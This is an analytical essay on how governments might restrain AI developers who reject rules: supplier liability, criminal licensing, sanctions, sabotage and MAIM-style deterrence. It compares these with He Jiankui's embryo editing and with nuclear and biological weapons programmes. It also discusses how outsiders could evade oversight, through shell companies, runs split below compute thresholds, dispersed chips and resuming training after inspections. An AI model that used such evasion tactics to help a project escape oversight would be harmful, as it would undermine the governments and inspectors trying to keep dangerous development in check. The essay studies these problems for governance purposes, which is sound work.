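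The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does even less about developers who don't sign it. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a developer can decline to sign.

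### Customers, suppliers and staff

Governments also have tools that work without the developer's agreement. The mildest is to exclude the developer from a market, which requires little information because officials can see what is on sale. Governments can also regulate actors other than the developer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven kinds of actor that a law on AI can target, including chipmakers, cloud providers, the platforms that distribute applications, and the people who use them. A government that can't fine a foreign developer may still be able to fine the app store that carries the developer's product.

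Exclusion hurts an outside company because sales pay for chips. If losing half its income halved its computing, the earlier formula gives a delay of about six months. The company could reduce the loss by selling in other countries. It could also stop selling and use the model only internally, or give the weights away. An order to remove the weights from hosting services would slow new downloads but leave existing copies in use, so this tool does almost nothing to a small group.

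A government could put pressure on cloud providers, chip sellers and investors by making them liable for harm if they knowingly supplied a developer that broke the rules. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss giving responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That might well be a cloud provider, because it already knows who is paying for 29,000 chips.

The developer may be a poor target for lawsuits. The American state laws count an incident as catastrophic if it seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A company with $100 million can't pay for damage on that scale, so it has little to fear from liability beyond $100 million. A large supplier has more to lose, but a small group that already owns its machines has no supplier left to sue. To hold investors liable, the government has to know who they are. The statements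 required in New York and Illinois would help, since a privately held developer must name everybody who owns at least 5 percent, but only large developers have to file them. The outsider could respond by using its founder's own money, borrowing abroad or buying through shell companies.

Licensing backed by criminal law would require developers to get permission before a large training run, and those responsible for an unlicensed run could go to prison. To enforce this, the government has to discover the run while it is under way or soon after. It can prosecute anyone on its territory and sometimes people other countries are willing to extradite.

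Prison matters because fines only work up to the amount a developer can pay. If a developer expects to gain $1 billion from breaking the rule and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter it. Few outsiders could pay that much. The threat of prison also frightens employees who don't share the director's convictions, and a large run needs many employees. Illinois already protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers to the authorities, whatever the company's revenue. An outside company would find it hard to train a frontier model in a country where every engineer risked prison and any of them could report it. It would probably move abroad, or divide the work into runs that each appeared to fall below the threshold.

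### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If the outsider is abroad, a government can freeze its assets, forbid banks and suppliers to deal with it, and do the same to the state that protects it. To do this, officials need to know which companies and accounts belong to the project. Sanctions affect only those who trade or travel in countries that apply them. A state-backed laboratory can turn to suppliers at home and in countries that don't, and its government can retaliate with its own sanctions. Like restrictions on chip exports, sanctions would probably raise the outsider's costs without cutting it off completely.

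A government can use sabotage or military force without a court or the host government's consent, but it needs much better information. It has to know where the project is, what the project is doing and, ideally, how close it is to something dangerous. These methods are mainly for developers under another state's protection, because a domestic government can send the police to a small group or an outside company.

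Even a successful attack may only delay an outsider. By the same formula, losing nine-tenths of its chips would set it back about 1.6 years. The staff's knowledge and copies of the model would probably survive. The outsider would also learn to disperse or bury its computers, which would make the next attack harder.

A 2025 proposal would use the threat of such attacks to keep states from racing. Its proponents call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that states that understand what AI means for their security will sabotage any rival project that threatens them. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training, and escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

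*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises doubts about detection and argues that such a standoff is stable only while states can see into one another's projects and disrupt them. They probably can as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. The standoff also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and small groups, but insecure enough for a rival's intelligence service to watch and sabotage them. A government that protected its laboratories' weights as well as it could might therefore weaken the standoff.

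Poor detection also makes escalation more likely, because a state may attack the wrong site. If one in 20 large data centres hosts a forbidden project, and spies identify 90 percent of those but also accuse 10 percent of the innocent ones, then about two in three of the accused sites are innocent. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of threatened sabotage and low in one with a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour the halt.

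MAIM's proponents reply that big data centres are conspicuous and that large projects employ many people whom spies can recruit. One of them says about a third of their discussion of MAIM deals with verification. Verification is a good answer to false accusations. If inspections cut the share of innocent sites accused from 10 percent to 1 percent, more than four in five accusations would be correct. To limit escalation, the proponents want states to make clear in advance which acts would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

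These replies are fairly persuasive for two governments with large, known projects, but they help much less with an outsider. Deterrence could work on a state-backed laboratory, because its government has cities, an economy and other data centres to lose. It could also work indirectly on an outside company, if its host country would rather close it down than have it bombed. It can't work on a small group that nobody has found, or on a director who thinks success is worth any punishment. Sabotage would have to actually stop their work, because the threat of it wouldn't deter them.

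Plan A applies a similar threat to the two governments that sign it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, covers "mutually assured compute destruction" as a way to enforce a slowdown. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan describes this as a stalemate in which either side can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts the loss of its own. The scenario puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the scenario treats the host countries as convenient geography, and that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability.

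This arrangement gives the government behind a hidden project something to lose, though it can't destroy the project. A state that hid 1 percent of its chips would risk losing the other 99 percent if inspectors found out. That is a strong reason not to cheat while the lawful chips are worth more than the project, but it weakens as the project gets closer to an AI that could make those chips irrelevant.

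### Countries that stay out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition offer holdout countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they still refused to join, the coalition would withhold AI chips and the machines that make them, then use diplomacy and economic sanctions. If a country was working towards superintelligence anyway, members could escalate to any other means they had of disrupting the work. The MIRI researchers expect nearly all states to join because of American and Chinese influence.

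Plan A relies more on shared benefits. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, without a global regulator.

Friedman thinks Plan A's supporters greatly underestimate how hard it would be to get these countries to join. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have their own interests and leverage, and he expects them to bargain over sovereignty, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits. His objection is strongest for the countries the coalition needs most. A country with no chip industry is easy to pressure by refusing it chips, but the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, could demand a great deal before it agreed to withhold exports from anyone.

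The designs also give holdouts different incentives to join. Under Plan A, the lawful models keep improving for years, so a country that stays out gives up more each year. Under MIRI's halt, members can offer only the AI that already exists, while a holdout that kept developing would eventually have something better. MIRI's coalition therefore has to rely more on coercion and sustain it for longer.

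A holdout can threaten the agreement long before it is able to build superintelligence. The MIRI researchers admit that world leaders may come to weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders wrongly believe that a holdout is about to succeed, they may abandon the agreement. Members therefore need reliable information about holdouts almost as much as they need ways to stop them.

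### Surveillance, power and harmless developers

Finding developers who hide requires monitoring many people who are doing nothing wrong. The MIRI researchers accept that a government could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. They want safeguards such as narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency. They also argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it.

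That comparison justifies a lot of monitoring if superintelligence is close and a race is the only alternative, but it doesn't justify the same monitoring for a more modest rule. To enforce a licence for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors need to watch big data centres and the companies that rent them out. They would have to consider offices and homes only once dangerous runs fit on a few chips. Privacy is therefore another reason to act while training still needs large sites.

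Enforcement may also favour the companies that already lead the industry. Curl and Rozenshtein note that measures to decentralise AI can make enforcement harder. A regulator with five companies to inspect has an easier job than one with 500, and may come to prefer an industry of five. Fixed costs also favour large companies. If lawyers and audits cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 25 percent for one with $20 million.

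The number of harmless developers a rule covers depends on its compute threshold. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in its median scenario, 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. In the median scenario, only about 11 of the models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest training run, so most models above a fixed threshold would be well behind the frontier by then.

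Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because there are good reasons to move it in both directions. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, so the threshold would have to rise about 450-fold in four years to keep pace with them. But if methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 81-fold in that time, and a threshold meant to catch that capability would have to fall with it. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, but it still has to choose whether to track the largest runs or the compute needed for dangerous capabilities.

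The American revenue test targets the leading developers and spares start-ups. New York also exempts academic research at its universities. But the California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation.

States could close part of the gap fairly easily by applying the main duties to any frontier developer with at least $500 million in either revenue or compute spending. That would cover a rich company without a product and still exempt small firms. It would not cover a small group that has downloaded a dangerous model, and neither would any threshold based on training compute.

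### Tests of whether a tool works

Compliance by Anthropic or OpenAI would be weak evidence that these laws can restrain developers who refuse to follow them, because both companies published safety plans before any law required it. Better evidence would come from developers who would rather not comply.

New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements. Researchers could compare those lists with Epoch AI's database of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If five of 30 models came from developers missing from the lists, officials could ask whether those developers were exempt because they had too little revenue or no users in the state, or were ignoring the law. New York's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2028. If it lists many incidents from large companies and none from smaller ones, the smaller ones probably aren't reporting theirs, though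 they might be safer.

A government could test licensing and supplier checks by having a team pose as an outside company. It could give the team a shell company, a cover story and enough money for 29,000 chips, and tell it to start an unlicensed run without attracting attention. If most providers refused the team, or reported it within a few weeks, the checks would probably stop an ordinary outside company. If the team got its chips within three months, the law would delay such a company by about three months.

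Analysts should judge market bans and sanctions by their effect on the target's next model rather than on its sales. A ban that halves a company's foreign revenue has not slowed it if its next training run starts on time and at the planned size. Another measure is the price the company pays for computing. At twice the normal rate, the same budget buys half as much, which amounts to roughly six months' delay.

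Nobody can safely test military deterrence, but governments can measure how accurate their intelligence is. Before inspectors visit a group of data centres, intelligence agencies could secretly record which ones they believe are training large models, then compare that list with what the inspectors find. An agency that wrongly accused one site in ten should not recommend a strike based on its list alone.

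## What slowed outsiders in nuclear, biological and gene-editing work

Governments have barely begun to use such tools against AI developers, so most of the evidence about people who reject the rules comes from other fields. Several states built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union and a Japanese cult worked on biological weapons in secret, and a Chinese scientist edited human embryos when most of his peers thought it was far too early to do so.

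### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that a woman had given birth to twin girls from them. He had tried to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells, a change the girls could pass on to their children. Scientific consensus and the rules in much of the world were against such changes, but nothing stopped him, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) observes.

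The consensus was less firm than it later sounded. According to *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), a committee of the American national academies concluded in 2017 that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, and He Jiankui insisted he had met them all. One historian of biomedicine thinks the committee should have set a clearer limit. The bioethicist Alta Charo doubts that even a call for a moratorium would have changed He Jiankui's mind.

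He Jiankui depended on many other people. Other scientists had invented and published the editing tool, CRISPR. A Shenzhen programme for returning researchers had reportedly given him $6 million, which he used to launch a DNA-sequencing company. An AIDS charity in Beijing helped him find couples, and he needed staff who could carry out fertility treatment. He also had an ethics approval from a private hospital, with seven signatures. The chairman of the hospital's ethics committee had once been a director of his company. The hospital says the committee never met and suspects someone forged the signatures.

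His publicist later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. Some objected strongly. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour explaining to him why the plan was wrong and assumed he had succeeded in dissuading him, but the trial was already well under way. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, criticised the experiment when he heard about the pregnancy and asked not to be kept informed, but he remained an adviser to the company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) report in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.

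None of the 60 is known to have alerted the authorities in time. If each had independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than 5 percent. Their decisions were not really independent, since many knew one another, and some heard only after the pregnancy had begun. Even so, private disapproval evidently did not lead people to report him. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies* (Kofler, 2019) notes that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) argues for giving such people somewhere to report their concerns.

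The twins were born 19 months after He Jiankui applied for ethics approval, and disapproval does not seem to have delayed him at any point. The advocate of shunning reckless AI groups expected them to lose colleagues and know-how, but He Jiankui lost his only after the news broke. Journals could deny him recognition but could not stop the experiment. His paper was still unpublished more than a year after the birth, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). But when leading Western journals rejected the first report of human embryo editing in 2015, partly on ethical grounds, a Beijing publication printed it instead, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies* (2018).

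Legal action came late but was much more forceful. Within days of the news, China ordered the team to stop. He Jiankui lost his university post, and Distillations, a history-of-science podcast, cites a December 2019 CBS News report that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. China also tightened its rules on embryo research. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but Russian health officials called this premature. No birth is known to have followed.

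Prison and public condemnation probably deterred imitators, but we can't tell which mattered more. Doctors also had a reason to wait because, by He Jiankui's own account, one of the twins in his experiment would not be protected from HIV. A determined imitator might go abroad. He Jiankui had considered Thailand for a later business because its rules might be friendlier. He had also discussed opening a clinic with a New York fertility doctor who had already gone to Mexico for a different procedure that the United States doesn't allow.

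### Nuclear weapons outside the treaty

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state that cannot buy either has to build large, expensive plants to produce it, an obstacle He Jiankui never faced.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, and all other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The dates below are approximate because these governments hid much of their work and historians disagree about when each programme began.

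| State | Start | First bomb or test | Years | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1957, reactor deal with France | By 1967, most analysts think | 10 | France |
| India | 1964, approval of research on explosives | Test in 1974 | 10 | Canadian and American supplies for peaceful use |
| South Africa | 1974, decision to build | Around 1980 | 6 | Disputed |
| Pakistan | 1972, decision to build | Probably able by the mid-1980s, tests in 1998 | About 13 to the first capability | European designs and parts, China |
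| North Korea | 1986, reactor in operation | Test in 2006 | 20 | Soviet training, later the Khan network |

The Manhattan Project took about three years. The five later programmes took at least twice as long, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. None had the resources of the United States, and producing the fissile material was usually the slowest part.

Norms and treaty law did little to restrain these states directly, since three of them never promised to forgo nuclear weapons and North Korea abandoned its promise. They probably had more effect on suppliers. After India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its test device, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate restrictions on sales. In a 2012 count by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, successful programmes that began before 1970 took about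 seven years on average, and later ones took about 17.

Hymans blames the ten-year difference mostly on bad management rather than on the controls. In a set of reviews, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), he argues that the states and groups keenest on such weapons today are the least likely to succeed because they routinely violate the norms of scientific professionalism. If he is right, leaders who bully their scientists slow their own programmes even without outside intervention.

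### What the Khan network could sell

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that served a European uranium-enrichment company. He took designs and knowledge of the suppliers home to Pakistan, which then bought many of the parts it needed from European businesses. Khan later built a private network that sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western intelligence agencies watched parts of the network for years before helping to break it up in 2003 and 2004. Khan confessed on television, Pakistan's president pardoned him, and he spent about five years under house arrest.

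Khan's designs saved time mainly for buyers who could already do much of the work. Libya bought equipment and designs from his network, but much of the equipment was still in boxes when the government gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran, which had more engineers and a larger industrial base, went on to build thousands of machines derived from what it had bought.

Fear made matters worse in Libya, which, like Iraq, never got a bomb. Eden cites research describing how frightened scientists and officials in both countries gave their dictators unrealistic accounts of how fast the work was going.

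### Can a weapon be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make a more ambitious claim about know-how in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Using the historical record and designers' recollections, they argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argue, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work, even with all the documents.

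One of their examples is Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. One of the reviewers in the roundtable adds that in the early 2000s, after many specialists had retired, the United States had trouble reproducing a material for its Trident warheads.

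Five states outside the treaty did reinvent nuclear weapons, even though many of their weapons scientists had never worked at an established weapons laboratory. A lack of inherited know-how can therefore delay a well-funded state but won't necessarily stop it. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory also asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information, and its experts judged the result credible. But the physicists produced only a paper design, and Los Alamos had needed thousands of people to build a working weapon.

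Know-how is also hard to separate from everything else a programme needs. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis asks how essential know-how is, and begins by listing many other requirements, including nuclear material, money, computing and institutions able to run a big construction project. A country short of skilled people is often short of several of these too, so we can't tell from its slow progress how much the missing skill slowed it down.

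MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualified claim still holds despite these objections. Losing know-how would lengthen a weapons programme, perhaps by years. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of know-how as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions.

### Secrecy in biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, thinks know-how matters even more in her field, because access to materials doesn't hold a programme back in the same way. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a new Soviet institute whose leading virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced specialists from another institute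 trained them. Former American scientists told her they had needed about two decades.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the secrecy hampered the programme considerably. Officials kept facilities from working directly with one another to limit what anyone knew, and scientists could not pass on their progress. Party officials and the secret police interfered, and staff sometimes faked results to avoid punishment. In its last 20 years, the programme had enormous resources but failed to produce the intended weapons based on genetically engineered agents.

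She found similar problems in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum spent about six years and $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. When it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, it lost some of what its members had learned. Danzig (2011), in a study for CNAS, found that the leaders did most of the work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with the right skills. Aum's hierarchy also gave resources to people with poor judgement. Danzig concluded that police pressure can substantially inhibit such work even when it doesn't deter it.

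Bleek notes in *CNS Issue Brief* that failure did not change Aum's intentions. After obstacles delayed one kind of weapon, the cult used another, releasing a chemical nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killing more than a dozen people.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to secrecy. The American biological programme ended before the treaty and didn't have to hide from inspectors, but it also disappointed the military after 27 years of low priority and poor coordination. The Soviet programme also suffered from rigid central planning and political purges, neither of which had anything to do with the treaty. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) treats secrecy as aggravating organisational problems that open programmes also have, which seems a fair reading of her cases.

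The Manhattan Project, which was also secret but succeeded in three years, counts against any stronger claim. Alexander Montgomery, another of the roundtable's reviewers, credits Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and getting people on different parts of the work to cooperate. A project can evidently hide from outsiders and still let its own scientists talk to one another, if it has a protected site large enough to bring them together.

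Hymans also objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success clearly enough. He points out that an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet plant in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. She replies that an accident is not a weapon, and that by her definition the Soviet Union did succeed in making some weapons. But for anyone who mainly fears accidents, a badly run programme may be more worrying than a well-run one.

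The ban seems to have led governments that were willing to comply to give up a kind of weapon, while those that cheated had to accept the difficulties of working in secret. Montgomery suggests that if the work is so difficult, it might be better to let hostile governments waste their money on it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, because some groups may succeed where others can't, and American intelligence has a poor record of telling which ones can.

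### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table sets the main obstacles in each field beside those for AI.

| | Norms | Law | Materials | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | No visible delay before the birth | Stopped He Jiankui afterwards | Fairly easy to get | Widely shared |
| Nuclear weapons | Little direct effect on states outside the treaty | Restricted exports | Main obstacle | Delayed weak programmes most |
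| Biological weapons | Helped to sustain the ban | Forced violators to hide | Seldom the main obstacle | Main obstacle |
| AI | Strongest where the developer needs recruits | Mostly requires documents so far | Chips, mainly for training | Partly built into models anyone can download |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material, because few firms can make them and a large training run needs thousands. But a state has few innocent reasons to want highly enriched uranium, whereas businesses buy millions of AI chips for ordinary work, so a hidden project can divert chips from a much larger lawful trade. The nuclear record supports controlling chips at the factory, but it gives little reason to expect that inspectors could track them as closely as they track uranium.

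Know-how does protect one part of the AI supply chain, chip manufacturing. SMIC has had far more failures than TSMC with a comparable process. This kind of skill is hard to write down or steal, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument fits it well. A state that lost its chip engineers would have to relearn much of their work even if it kept every manual.

Trained models come much closer than laboratory equipment to being a black box that gives everyone the same results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against treating a technology as such a box, because users still need skill to make laboratory equipment work. But anyone with suitable hardware who downloads a model's weights gets the same model as an expert does, without having to know how it was trained. A small group can use a downloaded model the same day, whereas Libya could not do much with boxes of equipment.

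Uninvention would therefore fail for any model whose weights are public. It might work for the skill of building the next model, but the evidence is discouraging. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, whereas the new Soviet institute needed five years even with help. AI researchers can copy code exactly, test a change in hours or days, and don't have to keep organisms alive. Lack of unwritten know-how probably delays a competent AI laboratory by months, unless the method depends on experience with very large clusters.

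AI may also supply some of the missing know-how. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly because a beginner needs an experienced person to watch and correct the work. Most AI research work is code, text and test results, which a model can read, so a model can do some of the correcting. METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI doing AI research. A group that once needed 50 specialists might manage with ten and a good model, and refusals to work with the group would then slow it less.

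Secrecy should still slow a covert project, particularly if it has to scatter its chips and keep its teams apart. If secrecy halved the rate at which the project improved its methods, closing a 100-fold compute gap with a fixed stock of chips would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. The slowdown would be smaller if the project could read published methods or bring everyone together on one protected site, as the Manhattan Project did with its bomb designers at Los Alamos. AI that replaces staff makes it easier to use a single site, because fewer people need to know about the project. Secrecy would hardly slow a state-backed laboratory, which has no inspectors to hide from.

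Inspections may also disrupt AI work less than biological work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even an inspection that finds nothing can set a secret programme back, because staff lose work and experience when they hide or move. AI developers routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one after an interruption. They lose some computing time but little training progress, unless inspectors find the copies.

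He Jiankui most resembles the director of an outside company, who needs staff, money and a workplace, and can lose all three. His case suggests that colleagues will not reliably report such a person unless they know whom to tell and expect somebody to act. The whistleblower protections in the AI laws meet part of that need, but they don't cover suppliers or scientific advisers abroad.

Aum is the closest match to the small group, and its case is the least reassuring of the historical ones. Aum failed largely because it lacked skilled people and could not look for them openly. A similar group today could privately consult a capable model, and if it had downloaded the weights, no company could see what it asked.
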